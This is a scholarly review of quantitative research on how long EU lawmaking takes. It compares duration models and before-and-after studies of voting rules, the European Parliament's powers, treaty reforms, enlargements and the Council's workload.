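Before making a proposal, the Commission normally consults the people affected, gathers evidence and asks its own departments to comment on the draft. It sometimes cuts these steps short. After complaints, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, made recommendations to the Commission. The Commission promised to hold targeted consultations on urgent proposals, give reasons for shortening any internal consultation, and publish the supporting evidence within three months of adopting a proposal. The Ombudsman replied that the concrete steps were still not clear enough. Duration studies do not capture any time the Commission saves before the proposal. They could record a longer duration if a hasty draft needs more amendments.

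Delays can also occur after the political decisions. *How long is the EU legislative process?* (2025), a review by the law firm Clifford Chance, found that financial services laws from the 2019–2024 term took between less than a month and almost nine months to go from Parliament's vote on the final text to publication. Studies that stop at signature leave out the last part of this interval, the wait for publication.

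From 2010 to 2021, the average directive took 204 days longer to reach signature than the average regulation. The gap is probably wider by the time the laws take effect, because national governments must implement directives, although legislators can also postpone the date from which a regulation applies. Official information on how long national implementation takes is incomplete because, as the European Parliament has noted, some governments report problems with it late or not at all.

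## Statistical models of voting rules and Parliament's power

Raw averages mix the effect of a voting rule with the effects of other features of the proposals it applies to. A tax directive may be slow because it needs unanimity, because it is a directive, or because it concerns tax. Golub in 1999 and Schulz and König in 2000 tried to separate these influences with log-logistic models, which estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Both found that majority voting shortens decisions and that a stronger Parliament lengthens them. They disagreed about the size of the effects, and so about whether the treaty reforms had made the EU faster or slower.

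### Directives from 1974 to 1995

Golub modeled how long the Council took to adopt 1,141 proposed directives. The variables include the voting rule, Parliament's role, the enlargements, the treaty reforms and the number of pending proposals. When a proposal rested on several treaty articles with different voting rules, Golub used the strictest rule, because the Council had to follow it.

In 1974–79, directives subject to majority voting took 74% less time than those subject to unanimity. This is evidence against the view that the Luxembourg Compromise had made the formal voting rules irrelevant.

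Majority voting's speed advantage nearly disappeared after Margaret Thatcher became British prime minister in 1979. The coefficient for majority voting is −1.36, but the model adds 1.22 for majority-vote proposals from 1979 onward. The sum is −0.14, which means majority voting shortened decision times by only 13% (e^(−0.14) = 0.87). Proposals under unanimity took 38% longer than before, while those under majority voting took 362% longer. Golub attributes this "Thatcher effect" to her aggressive style and her threats to obstruct EU decisions until Britain got money back from the common budget.

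In the spatial model, a single extreme government delays unanimous decisions much more than majority decisions. Golub found the reverse. Perhaps the other ministers became less willing to outvote Britain, but Golub's statistical model cannot test this. Its Thatcher variable equals 1 for every proposal from 1979 to 1995, although she left office in 1990, so it captures any lasting change that began around 1979, whatever the cause.

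The 13% estimate is also imprecise. Golub calls the remaining difference significant but gives no standard error (a measure of uncertainty) for the sum of the two coefficients. If the estimates for the years before and after 1979 are independent, the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.25. The data would then be consistent with anything from 47% less time to 43% more.

Parliament's new powers slowed decisions, whereas majority voting sped them up. Decisions took 147% longer under the cooperation procedure than under consultation, and 174% longer under co-decision. Golub concluded that each increase in Parliament's power caused further delay. But the evidence that co-decision was slower than cooperation is weak, because their coefficients differ by only 0.11 and the standard error for co-decision alone is 0.23.

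Golub also reported that majority decisions slowed by 91% after the Maastricht Treaty, which he saw as a sign of a new "veto culture". This estimate was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and not even at that level when he fitted either of his two alternative curves.

### All binding proposals from 1984 to 1994

Schulz and König modeled how long 5,183 proposals for directives, regulations and decisions took, including the type of law, the policy area and the year of the proposal in the model. Proposals took 4.8 times as long under unanimity as under majority voting, and a formal role for Parliament added 286% to the time. Directives took 81% longer than regulations and decisions. Proposals outside the EU's core economic subjects took 73% longer than trade proposals and 195% longer than internal market proposals, with agriculture and competition in between.

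The published coefficients can also be turned into days. In a log-logistic model, the median duration is 1/a, and Schulz and König set a equal to e raised to the sum of the coefficients that apply. For a 1984 regulation on agriculture, under unanimity and with no formal role for Parliament, the sum is

−7.030 + 0.727 = −6.303

where −7.030 is the constant and 0.727 is the coefficient for agriculture. The median is e^6.303, or 546 days. Majority voting adds 1.574 to the sum, which cuts the median to 113 days. A formal role for Parliament then subtracts 1.351, which raises it to 437 days.

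The figure of 113 days is close to the actual median of about 110 for proposals from the mid-1980s. That makes sense, because about 80% of the proposals came under majority voting and most concerned agriculture or trade. The estimate for Parliament is based on far fewer proposals. Parliament had a formal role in only about 360, so Schulz and König combined cooperation and co-decision in one variable.

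For these 360 or so proposals, the adoption rate had two peaks instead of one. Schulz and König suggest that this may be because the two procedures had different deadlines for second readings. If so, part of Parliament's effect came from the extra procedural steps and not from disagreement about policy.

In the model, a proposal from 1993 took 2.4 times as long as one from 1984, even with voting rule, Parliament's role, instrument and subject held constant. Parliament's greater involvement therefore can't be the whole reason that EU decisions became slower in the early 1990s.

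### Whether majority voting made up for Parliament's delay

The Single European Act moved many proposals from unanimity and consultation to majority voting and cooperation. Golub concluded that Parliament's new powers under cooperation added more time than majority voting saved. Schulz and König's estimates suggest the opposite. For a 1988 internal market directive, they imply a median decision time of 680 days under the old rules and 544 days, or 20% less, under the new ones.

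Golub's conclusion depends on how he treated some uncertain estimates. His model allows the effect of majority voting to change when Greece joined in 1981, when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, and when the Single European Act took effect in 1987. The coefficients for these changes are −0.444, −0.099 and −0.270, all implying faster decisions under majority voting. None is statistically significant, so Golub in effect treated them as zero. With all three included, the estimated reduction in decision time from majority voting in 1987–93 is 61% instead of 13%.

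The following table shows how this choice changes the combined effect. It sets the duration under unanimity and consultation at 100. The last column uses the estimates for all binding proposals, with cooperation and co-decision combined.

| Rules | Directives, uncertain changes set to zero | Directives, all estimates included | All binding proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting and consultation | 87 | 39 | 21 |
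| Majority voting and cooperation | 214 | 95 | 80 |

Golub's claim that the reform slowed decisions rests on the figure of 214. But a statistically insignificant effect is not necessarily zero, and three estimates in the same direction can add up to a large effect. In his full model, the combined effect is close to zero.

The 20% saving from Schulz and König's estimates is also uncertain. The two relevant coefficients give a net effect of 0.22, with a standard error of about 0.19 if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. Together, the two models are compatible with a reform that made little difference to speed.

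### Directives or every kind of law

In his 2008 reply, König counted how often ministers discussed a proposal in the Council to test Golub's view that directives are the most contentious laws. Between July 1987 and October 1993, they discussed 362 regulations but only 129 directives. Trade, fisheries and the budget produced almost no directives, so a sample of directives leaves these subjects out.

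König's counts also give Golub some support. From 1984 to early 2003, they total 235 contested directives out of 1,044 (23%) and 822 contested regulations out of 5,358 (15%). A directive was therefore more likely to be contested than a regulation, although most contested proposals were regulations.

Hand-picked examples are less reliable than either sample. Claus-Dieter Ehlermann, a former Commission insider, compared sixteen slow directives from before the Single European Act with twelve fast ones from after it. Among his chemicals directives, the decision time fell from 48 months to 13. Golub picked other laws from the same policy categories and got the opposite result, with chemicals directives taking 5 months before the reform and more than 41 after it. He also questioned the importance of some of Ehlermann's cases, which included rules on motorcycles and lawnmowers.

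### Rules that change while a proposal is pending

Schulz and König's model apparently gives each proposal a single voting rule, even if a treaty changed the rule while the proposal was pending. Golub had criticized an earlier version of their work for this, saying it seriously weakened the conclusions.

Counting a proposal's whole wait under the voting rule it started with probably matters little for farm and trade proposals under majority voting, because most of them passed within months and few were pending when the treaty changed. It matters more for proposals under unanimity, which often waited for years. If a 1985 proposal passed in 1989 because the rule had changed, the model would count all four years as time under unanimity, and its estimate for unanimity would mix the effects of both rules.

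In 1999, Golub avoided this mixture by censoring proposals still pending on the date of each reform. Later work on his data seems instead to have split such proposals into separate records for the periods under different rules. The public data set behind a 2007 re-analysis has 3,001 observations, although the collection covers only 1,669 directives, according to RDocumentation's *GolubEUPData*.

### Effects that change as proposals age

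In 2007, Golub fitted a new model to the 1,669 directives, which date from 1968 to 1998. He again found that majority voting made decisions faster, and that Parliament's powers and extreme differences among governments made them slower. (Enlargement also went with faster decisions.) This was a Cox model in which the effect of a voting rule could change with the age of the proposal:

h(t) = h₀(t)·e^(βx + γx·ln t)

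Here x is 1 under majority voting and 0 under unanimity, so the adoption rate under majority voting is e^β·t^γ times the rate under unanimity. If e^β is 3, γ is −0.5 and t is in months, this ratio is 3 at one month, 1.5 at four months, 1 at nine months and 0.75 at sixteen months. In this invented example, majority voting raises the adoption rate only during the first nine months.

Golub and Steunenberg (2007), in *How Time Affects EU Decision-Making*, calculated how the effects of the cooperation procedure and majority voting combine as a proposal ages. König quotes their results as showing that the delay from cooperation outweighed the time saved by majority voting for the first eight months. The two effects canceled out for the next eight months, and after that majority voting had the stronger effect. This pattern is plausible because a second reading takes time even when everyone agrees,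 while majority voting helps most when one or two governments would otherwise block a proposal. It may also explain why studies that report a single average disagree about the combined effect.

König objected that Golub had not justified using the logarithm of time. Another function could produce a different pattern, and neither theory nor a published test showed that this one was right. The objection is fair, but the log-logistic model that Schulz and König used is also restrictive. In that model, the ratio between two groups' adoption rates must move steadily toward 1 and cannot cross it. With their estimates, the ratio for majority voting over unanimity starts at about 4.1 and then falls toward 1, so the model could not have shown a reversal like the one that Golub and Steunenberg reported.

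König points out that the effect of majority voting might also seem to change as proposals age because of differences between proposals that the models leave out. If majority voting doubled every proposal's chance of passing at every age, the easy proposals would soon pass and mostly hard ones would remain. Under unanimity, some easy ones would still be pending. The two adoption rates would then move closer together, although majority voting still doubled each proposal's chances. So Schulz and König's finding of equal rates after 300 days does not show that majority voting has stopped helping.

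### The Thatcher effect and governments' positions

The models also differ in how they represent disagreement among governments. Golub used variables for periods, such as the years since Thatcher took office. König instead measured governments' positions in *Divergence or convergence?* (2007), which covers 9,131 proposals from 1984 to 1999. He scored the election manifestos of the parties in each government and averaged the scores. For each proposal, he then calculated the distance between the two most extreme governments in that policy area.

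Greater distances were associated with slower decisions in agriculture, trade and the internal market, but not under the treaty's "common rules", which include competition. Majority voting still made decisions faster. Parliament's participation slowed them modestly, far less than the 286% found in König's earlier work with Schulz.

The link between disagreement and delay is more convincing here than in a model with only period variables, but the measure of disagreement is crude. A government's score on the internal market depends on how favorably its parties wrote about free enterprise, personal freedom and decentralization, which is a poor guide to whether it wants a common EU standard for a particular product. In addition, under majority voting, which applied to 66% of the proposals, the relevant distance in the spatial model is between the pivotal governments, not the most extreme ones.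 König's results therefore support the general prediction that disagreement causes delay, but do not test the spatial model's more specific prediction.

In 2008, König used the same kind of data to question the Thatcher effect. Britain's position changed in 1979 on agriculture, the internal market and the general left–right scale, but it was seldom the most extreme in the Council on agriculture, trade or common rules.

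Golub and Steunenberg had found that the Thatcher effect later reversed and decisions became faster. They suggested that Thatcher's attitude changed after the Fontainebleau summit of June 1984, where the governments settled the budget dispute. König found hardly any change in Britain's position that year, but his data could not have shown one. The data came from manifestos, which parties write for elections, and Britain held no general election between 1983 and 1987. Manifesto scores for agriculture or trade also might not reflect a quarrel over budget payments.

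Golub (2008) answered König in the same issue of *European Union Politics* with *The Study of Decision-Making Speed in the European Union*, an article on the field's methods, data and theory.

### What holds across the models

In Golub's three models, Schulz and König's model and König's 2007 model, majority voting was associated with faster decisions and parliamentary participation with slower ones. The result holds for directives alone and for all binding laws, in log-logistic and Cox models, and with period variables and measured positions.

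Golub's studies all estimated the effect of majority voting to be in the same direction. König complained that the coefficient's sign had changed between studies, but this was only because the 1999 model explains durations and the later ones explain adoption rates. The Thatcher effect did change direction in König's comparison, slowing decisions in the 1999 study, speeding them up in the 2002 study and slowing them again in the 2007 study.

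Golub and Steunenberg also did not confirm the claim that co-decision caused more delay than cooperation, because they could not distinguish the two effects, however long a proposal had been pending. They found less evidence than Golub had of a norm of unanimity after Maastricht, which weakens his suggestion of a veto culture.

The main effects vary widely in size. For proposals from after 1979, Golub's 13% time saving means unanimity took about 1.15 times as long as majority voting, compared with 4.8 times in Schulz and König's model. The agreement among the five models is also weaker evidence than agreement among five independent tests would be, because all of them cover EU laws from roughly the same decades, and in all of them the same treaty articles determine which proposals need unanimity. An error from this shared feature would affect all five.

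### Directives adopted since 1990

Voting rules have a weaker effect in more recent data. Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2022), in *Factors behind legislative duration in the European Union*, fitted a Cox model to 1,124 directives adopted between 1990 and 2019. They found that the voting rule had no effect on duration after 2004, but that Parliament's fuller involvement under the ordinary legislative procedure still slowed decisions.

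This finding could mean that consensus became the practice under both rules as the Council grew. But the sample contains only directives that the EU adopted. A tax proposal that one government has vetoed for fifteen years would not appear in it, so the sample leaves out the delays that unanimity is most likely to cause.

The comparison also becomes harder over time, because by 2009 the treaties had moved most subjects to majority voting, leaving fewer new directives under unanimity. With few cases, even a considerable effect can fail to reach statistical significance. The study is a good reason not to apply estimates from the 1980s to the present Council, but it does not show that unanimity no longer causes delay.

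### What happens when ministers actually vote

Most studies infer the voting rule from the treaty and do not record whether ministers voted. *The Impact of Renunciation of Consensus on the Speed of Legislative Process* (2025), a further study by Kaveshnikov and Domanov, added this information for 2,546 directives and regulations adopted between 1994 and 2019. It used Council reports and voting records to separate laws that ministers adopted by consensus from those on which they held a recorded vote.

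Under the ordinary legislative procedure, laws adopted by consensus passed faster than those adopted by a vote. Kaveshnikov explains that an uncontroversial law is both quick to pass and likely to win everyone's support, while a vote often follows a long dispute that compromise failed to resolve. The Council would therefore not necessarily save time by always seeking consensus.

The results for the consultation procedure are more informative about the effect of the voting rule. Laws that required unanimity took much longer than laws that needed only a majority. When a majority was enough, whether ministers voted or reached a consensus made no meaningful difference to how long a law took.

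The shadow of the vote would explain this, since the possibility of a vote can influence ministers even when none is held. Kaveshnikov instead stresses the Council's continuing habit of seeking consensus. The two explanations are compatible, since ministers may prefer to persuade a reluctant colleague who knows they can outvote him.

The result for consultation seems to conflict with the finding of no effect after 2004, but the 2025 study also includes regulations and its data begin ten years before 2004, so most of the difference could come from the earlier years. Within consultation, Parliament's power is the same for both groups, so it cannot explain the gap between them.

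Kaveshnikov concludes that Parliament's larger role has lengthened lawmaking more than majority voting has shortened it, and that little room remains to speed it up by giving up consensus. That may be right for the average law, since majority voting already covers most subjects. It is less convincing for tax or foreign policy, where a single government can still block a decision.

### Different subjects under different rules

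The treaties reserve unanimity for sensitive subjects, and none of the models fully accounts for this. Golub's 1999 model has no variables for the main policy areas. Schulz and König include four but combine all other subjects, from taxation to research, into a single group. They warn that policy area is strongly correlated with the other variables, so some effects in earlier studies are probably due to subject matter.

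Their estimates give a rough idea of how serious this problem might be in their own model. The largest difference they measured between subjects was between the internal market and the combined group, where decisions took about three times as long. Unmeasured differences between the proposals under the two rules would have to multiply durations by nearly five to account for the whole effect of unanimity. A gap that large is possible, but it is more likely that subject matter explains part of the effect. The 13% in Golub's model is so small that even a minor difference in subject could account for it.

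Parliament's effect on how long decisions take is harder to separate from the effect of subject matter. Most consultation proposals in Schulz and König's sample concerned agriculture and trade, and many were routine. Cooperation and co-decision applied more often to new rules for the internal market or the environment. A formal role for Parliament may therefore partly indicate that a law was ambitious.

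The difference between 286% in this sample and 147% for cooperation in Golub's sample of directives fits that explanation, because Golub had left out most routine proposals. But König's later sample was as broad as the one he had used with Schulz and showed only a modest effect, so the choice of sample cannot explain all the variation.

The Commission's choices introduce another bias. Within legal limits, it selects the treaty article for a proposal, and it can choose one that allows majority voting when it expects resistance. It can also hold back a proposal that is sure to be vetoed. Together, these tactics would make proposals under majority voting more contentious on average and those under unanimity less so, and the measured difference in speed between the two rules would be too small.

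### Proposals that never pass

A voting rule can affect both whether a proposal passes and how long it takes. Golub seems to have left out withdrawn proposals, while Schulz and König's data probably include abandoned ones as very long delays. The studies by Kaveshnikov and Domanov cover only adopted laws.

In an invented example, the Commission makes ten proposals under each voting rule. Under unanimity, six pass within two years, and the Commission withdraws the other four after five years of deadlock. Under majority voting, nine pass within two years, and the Commission withdraws one. In a sample of adopted laws, 100% pass within two years under both rules. When the sample includes withdrawn proposals, the share is 60% under unanimity and 90% under majority voting.

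If deadlock is more common under unanimity, studies that leave out failed proposals understate the benefit of majority voting. They would also understate Parliament's effect if disputes with it led the Commission to withdraw proposals. Treating withdrawn proposals as still pending has the opposite problem, because it counts years when nobody was working on them.

A better method would estimate separate rates for adoption and withdrawal, then combine them into the probability that a proposal becomes law by a given date. The best way to control for subject matter would be to compare proposals on the same subject before and after a change from unanimity to majority voting, with no change in Parliament's role. Such cases are scarce because the major treaty reforms usually changed both at once.

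## Before-and-after comparisons of treaty reforms and enlargements

A treaty reform changes the rules for a subject on a known date, so researchers can compare similar laws under the old and new rules instead of comparing laws on different subjects.

Other things change over time too, such as the economy and the governments in office. To allow for this, researchers also track subjects whose rules stayed the same. If durations in both groups would have changed in the same proportion without the reform, its effect is

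effect = (A₂ / A₁) / (B₂ / B₁)

where A is the typical duration for subjects whose rules changed, B is the typical duration for the others, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after the reform. A result of 2 means that the reform doubled the time.

### Parliament's new veto under the Lisbon Treaty

Häge compared how long decisions took before and after the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect on 1 December 2009, using all 1,038 legislative proposals from 2005 to 2011. The rules had last changed just before 2005, so each proposal made before Lisbon came under a single set of rules until the treaty took effect. Häge treated proposals still pending on 1 December 2009 as censored on that date.

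He measured the time to the Council's first decision, formal or informal, instead of the time to final adoption. Co-decision can involve three readings, so timing the whole procedure would make it look slower than consultation just because it has more steps.

Two policy areas account for 92% of the proposals on subjects where Parliament gained a veto. In agriculture and fisheries, the Council already voted by qualified majority, so only Parliament's role changed. In police cooperation and criminal justice, the Council switched from unanimity to majority voting on the same day that Parliament gained its veto. The comparison groups are subjects whose rules did not change, such as food safety, asylum and visas.

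The table sorts the same proposals twice, first by Parliament's role and then by the Council's voting rule.

| Rules before and after Lisbon | Proposals before / after | Median days before | Median days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation, then co-decision | 200 / 75 | 251 | 581 |
| Consultation throughout | 85 / 17 | 389 | 370 |
| Co-decision throughout | 460 / 201 | 439 | 444 |
| Unanimity, then majority voting | 59 / 31 | 580 | 596 |
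| Unanimity throughout | 91 / 16 | 362 | 330 |
| Majority voting throughout | 595 / 246 | 433 | 449 |

The median decision time more than doubled where Parliament gained a veto but hardly changed in the two comparison groups. The formula gives an effect of 2.3 when the co-decision group is used as the comparison and 2.4 when the consultation group is used.

In agriculture and fisheries, the median decision time rose from 223 days to more than 544. The exact later figure is unknown because the Council had not yet decided enough of the later proposals when the data ended. The reform was the first to extend co-decision on a large scale without changing the voting rule, so it gives unusually clear evidence that Parliament's power slows the Council down.

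Extra readings cannot explain the delay, because Häge measured only the time up to the Council's first decision. He attributes the delay to the need to compromise with Parliament, and perhaps to harder bargaining among governments that want a strong starting position for those negotiations.

The reform's lasting effect may be smaller. The later proposals all date from the first 25 months of the new rules, when farm ministers and Parliament had little experience of bargaining as equals. Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi's mean for agricultural laws in 2010–2021 was 551 days, counted through to signature, which suggests that decisions later became faster, although that figure leaves out proposals that never passed. The Council also had a reason to finish farm laws before December 2009, while Parliament could still give only an opinion. If the Council did rush them, the earlier durations would be unusually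 short and the comparison would exaggerate the reform's effect.

### Majority voting under the Lisbon Treaty

Majority voting did not seem to save time. For the proposals that moved from unanimity to majority voting, the median time to a decision was 580 days before the reform and 596 after it. But 79% of these proposals concerned justice and home affairs, and most of those also became subject to Parliament's new veto. The veto may have added about as much time as majority voting saved.

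If the veto lengthened decisions on police and criminal justice by the same factor as in agriculture, at least 2.4, majority voting would have had to cut the time by about 59% to leave the total unchanged. Golub's full model implies a similar cut, 61%, for directives in 1987–93. However, the figures are equally consistent with neither the veto nor majority voting making any difference in this area.

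Asylum, visas and the other justice subjects with unchanged rules are of little help as a comparison because their later median is based on only four Council decisions. The median fell from 589 to 365 days and, by the formula, this would suggest that the combined reform lengthened decisions by 62%.

Very few proposals make it possible to separate the effect of Parliament's role from that of the voting rule. Häge found ten in justice and home affairs where only Parliament's role changed, and the later ones took slightly longer. For another ten, only the voting rule changed, and the later ones took less time. Both differences are in the expected direction, but ten proposals are far too few to support a conclusion about either effect.

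Häge also fitted a Cox model to all 1,038 proposals, in which majority voting appeared to shorten decisions considerably. But a regression produces an estimate even when some combinations of rules hardly occur in the data, because it relies on its assumptions where data are scarce. Häge therefore suggests reserving judgment on earlier findings about majority voting.

His criticism applies best to periods after 1987, when majority voting and parliamentary power usually spread together. It applies less to Golub's estimate for 1974–79, when Parliament had no veto under either voting rule, but that estimate still compares different subjects.

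### The Amsterdam and Nice treaties

In *Not all Treaties are Created Equal* (2016), Jørgen Bølstad and James Cross used interrupted time series analysis to estimate the total effect of three treaties on the speed of lawmaking. This method typically fits the trend before a reform and tests whether durations depart from it afterwards. They found that the Amsterdam Treaty of 1999 made lawmaking much faster, while the Nice Treaty of 2003 and the Lisbon Treaty had no notable effect. Kaveshnikov and Domanov likewise found that Amsterdam was the only treaty reform since 1990 to speed up directives.

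The Treaty of Amsterdam probably saved time by allowing Parliament and the Council to conclude co-decision at first reading. It also extended co-decision to more subjects. A reform can therefore increase Parliament's power and still save time if it shortens the procedure.

The finding on Lisbon is compatible with Häge's. Only about a quarter of the proposals he studied changed procedure, so even if their decision times doubled, the overall average would rise much less. The total effect also includes any time that majority voting saved.

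Without a comparison group, an interrupted time series cannot easily separate the effect of a treaty from the effects of other changes at about the same time. Kaveshnikov and Domanov found that a 2007 agreement between Parliament and the Council, which consolidated the use of trilogues, mattered more than most treaty reforms. But Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in the same year, and the Lisbon Treaty took effect less than three years later.

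### Enlargement

Enlargement is harder to study than a change in voting rules because a new member joins the Council for every policy area on the same day. No policy area can serve as a comparison group, so researchers can only compare earlier proposals with later ones and adjust for other differences.

In *The impact of the Eastern enlargement on the decision-making capacity*, Toshkov (2017) made the simplest comparison, using laws that the Commission proposed under co-decision between July 1994 and the end of 2012. The survival curves for proposals from before and after 1 May 2004, when ten countries joined, were almost the same. Directives passed faster after the enlargement, with more than 60% of the later proposals passing within two years, compared with slightly less than half of the earlier ones. According to Toshkov, a descriptive study by Best and Settembri (2008) also found no effect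 of this enlargement.

Studies that use regression models disagree with one another, as the table shows.

| Study | Laws | Enlargements tested | Speed after enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golub (1999) | Directives, 1974–95 | 1981, 1986 | No clear change |
| Golub (2007) | Directives, 1968–98 | 1973 to 1995 | Faster |
| Hertz and Leuffen (2011) | All binding proposals, 1976–2006 | 1981 to 2004 | Slower |
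| Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2022) | Directives adopted 1990–2019 | 1995 to 2013 | Slower after 1995 only |
| Toshkov (2017) | Co-decided laws, 1994–2012 (no regression) | 2004 | No change overall, faster for directives |

König's 2007 article is missing from the table because his model has no variable for enlargement. He inferred from the link between disagreement and delay that newcomers with different positions would slow the EU down, but he did not observe this effect. In his data, the median time to a decision rose from about 100 days in the late 1980s to about 140 in the early 1990s, before the 1995 enlargement.

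### Why the enlargement results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from imprecise estimates. For proposals under unanimity, Golub's 1999 model estimates that Greek membership added 9% to the time taken, but given his standard error, the effect could be anywhere from 22% less time to 53% more. For Spain and Portugal, the range is from 36% less to 65% more. These ranges rule out a very large slowdown but not a moderate one. The model has separate variables for the period after the Single European Act, so the estimate for Spain and Portugal depends on proposals from only 17 months, between January 1986 and June 1987. Golub followed none of these proposals beyond the end of that period.

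The results also depend on which laws a study includes. Hertz and Leuffen, the only ones to find a general slowdown, also have the only sample that includes directives, regulations and decisions under every procedure. A change in the mix of laws could explain part of that slowdown. Toshkov counts 1,275 regulations that the Council adopted, alone or with Parliament, in the five years to mid-1999, and 827 in the next five. If the drop was mostly in routine regulations, the remaining proposals were harder on average. The EU would then seem slower after 1995 even if no individual proposal took longer than it would have before.

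The studies also cover different periods. Hertz and Leuffen's data contain less than three years of proposals from after the 2004 enlargement, so their result depends mainly on earlier ones. Toshkov's earlier group includes almost five years of proposals from before the Amsterdam Treaty, when co-decision could not end at first reading. He accepts that early agreements probably explain part of the improvement for directives.

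In studies that span several enlargements, a variable for group size will also pick up other long-term trends unless the model accounts for them, because the number of members only rose during these years. Having data on thousands of proposals does not solve this, because the data cover only four or five enlargements. Kaveshnikov and Domanov's result for 1995 contradicts Golub's prediction that Austria, Finland and Sweden would cause little or no delay. But these countries joined 14 months after the Maastricht Treaty introduced co-decision, so the effects of the two changes are difficult to tell apart.

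The studies may also measure different things. Nugent (2016), in *Enlargements and Their Impact on EU Governance and Decision-Making*, argues that every enlargement except the first prompted treaty reforms or other changes that made decision-making more efficient. Toshkov's comparison includes the time those reforms saved. A model that holds voting rules and procedures constant excludes it and estimates the effect of extra members on speed under unchanged rules. Extra members could therefore slow decisions, as Hertz and Leuffen found, without the EU as a whole becoming slower.

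### Whether the new members blocked laws

In the spatial model, newcomers cause delay only if they widen disagreement. Toshkov tested this with an expert survey of governments' positions on individual policy issues. For 115 issues, the survey recorded the positions of at least seven of the twelve countries that joined in 2004 and 2007. These countries held similar positions on 79, and the outcome was close to their position about half the time. On 28 issues they shared a position close to the existing policy, but the EU moved away from that policy on 15 of them.

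Voting records show a similar pattern. On 382 Council decisions between 2007 and 2015, at least one government voted against or abstained. Toshkov divided these decisions into ten policy areas and found that the Central and Eastern European members formed a distinct group only on the environment.

Durations changed little after 2004 partly because the new member states seldom formed a united opposition and, when they did, often lacked the votes to stop a decision. However, the evidence covers only proposals that reached the Council, and the Commission may have held back others that it expected the new members to oppose.

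### Anticipation and changes in the Commission's proposals

Governments know well in advance that new members will join. *Business as usual* (2008), a study of how many laws the EU passes, found that existing members' anticipation of enlargement caused short-term rises and falls in output before it returned to normal. If ministers hurry to pass laws before new members gain a vote, the laws passed just before an enlargement will have taken unusually little time, and the proposals still pending will be the difficult ones. Comparing the year before with the year after would then exaggerate how much enlargement slows decisions.

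A before-and-after comparison can also understate a reform's effect if governments change their behaviour before the reform takes effect. Some writers believed that ministers had started to use majority voting in the years before the Single European Act of 1987. Golub tested this idea with backward lag, the age of directives when the Council adopts them. This lag rose sharply in 1982, before governments were discussing the Act, and fell to its lowest level around 1987. He concluded that ministers had not anticipated the Act and that it had not released a large number of blocked proposals.

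His second conclusion is less secure, because a surge of new directives that pass quickly lowers the median age even if the Council adopts many old ones in the same year. The jump in 1982 also shows that the Council could clear old disputes without any change in the rules, which every study of this kind has to take into account.

The Commission may respond to a reform or enlargement by making fewer contentious proposals. Decision times would then stay the same, or even fall, while the EU attempted less. The available counts show no large decline in activity. In Toshkov's data, the number of directives that the Council adopted, alone or with Parliament, fell by 20%, from 276 to 220, in the five years after mid-2004, while the number of regulations rose slightly. On subjects where Parliament gained a veto under Lisbon, Häge's figures imply about 3.4 proposals a month before the treaty and 3.0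 after. These counts do not show whether the proposals became less ambitious.

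## Workload, elections and the Council presidency

Treaty reforms and enlargements change the conditions for lawmaking every few years. Between these changes, decision times may also vary with the number of pending proposals, the time left until the next European election and the government holding the Council presidency.

### The backlog of pending proposals

Two early studies found that the Council handled new proposals faster when many others were waiting, although one would expect the opposite because ministers and officials have limited time. In 1990, Thomas Sloot and Piet Verschuren attributed the faster handling to "policy pressure", the number of proposals awaiting a decision when the Commission makes a new one. In Golub's 1999 model of directives, each additional pending proposal shortened the expected time for a new one by 0.7%.

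The coefficient is −0.007, so 100 more proposals would change the logarithm of the duration by −0.7. Since e^(−0.7) is about 0.5, a new directive would take about half as long. Given the published standard error of 0.003, the data are compatible with any reduction from about 10% to 72%.

This extrapolation is doubtful because only 135 of the proposals in Golub's data were still pending at the end of 1996, so 100 more would be a very large change. The formula also sets no minimum wait, so 500 more proposals would cut a two-year wait to 22 days.

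Faster decisions also tend to shrink the backlog. The Commission made 1,262 proposals in the 22 years Golub studied, or about 57 a year. At that rate, about 115 proposals are pending at any time if each waits two years, but only 57 if each waits one year. A large backlog could therefore persist alongside fast decisions only if it consisted mostly of old, stuck proposals. These take up little of anyone's time, so their number is a poor measure of workload.

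Golub's measure has other weaknesses. It adds the backlog from the previous year to all the proposals made in the current year, so a January proposal counts as competing with those that the Commission made in December of the same year. Every proposal from the same year gets the same value, which leaves only 22 values for 1,141 cases. A year with many easy proposals would score high on pressure and have short durations even if pressure had no effect.

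The raw figures suggest the opposite, since backlog and delays both surged from 1979. In the model, the variable for the years since Thatcher took office accounts for much of that slowdown, and the backlog variable helps explain the rest. The two estimates may therefore depend on each other. König reports that *How Time Affects EU Decision-Making*, Golub's 2007 reanalysis with Steunenberg, contradicted earlier findings on both variables.

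Sloot and Verschuren's result is weaker still, because they included only proposals adopted by October 1988. Their data therefore omit slow proposals made in the few years before that date. If the backlog was larger in those years, a larger backlog would appear to be associated with faster decisions.

The backlog also depends on how many proposals the Commission makes and withdraws, so a smaller backlog is not evidence that the Council is deciding faster. Golub found that the backlog grew by one-seventh between 1986 and 1992. He calculated that it would have grown by 40% by 1992 and by almost 60% by 1995 if the Commission had not withdrawn proposals and sharply cut the number of new ones.

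### Later findings on workload

Later studies disagree about whether a heavier workload slows or speeds up decisions. Kirpsza's literature review in *Time is of the essence* (2022) reports that Golub (2007) and Klüver and Sagarzazu (2013) both found slower decisions under a heavier workload. Hurka and Haag (2020) found the opposite for the period after the Lisbon Treaty, using a sample of 889 proposals from 2009 to 2018.

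*The Trio Presidency and the Efficiency of Council Decision-Making* (van Gruisen 2019), which includes workload as a control variable, gives mixed evidence on whether a heavier workload slows decisions. In its monthly analysis, each extra proposal that the Commission made in a month was associated with a 1% longer average duration for that month's proposals. In its analysis of individual proposals, each extra proposal in a year was associated with a 1% higher adoption rate. The second analysis also allows this effect to change as a proposal ages, so the overall direction is hard to determine.

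Some of this disagreement could reflect real differences in how workload affects decisions. A sudden wave of proposals might overload a working party for a few months, while a busy year might reflect a program that governments had already agreed to support. But because the measures and results differ so much, workload is not a sound basis for predicting how long a proposal will take.

### Election deadlines

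Kirpsza examined negotiators' incentives by applying survival analysis to 599 controversial laws that the Commission proposed and the EU adopted under co-decision between 1999 and 2009. Proposals passed faster if they were urgent or if negotiations took place before a European Parliament election.

Negotiators who are close to a deal have good reason to finish before the elections, which take place every five years, because a new Parliament may appoint a different rapporteur or want a different text. Kočí and Antal (2024), in *Doing the Same With Different Results*, describe closer cooperation between Parliament and the presidency before elections and little activity just after them. Several months can also pass before the new Commission is appointed.

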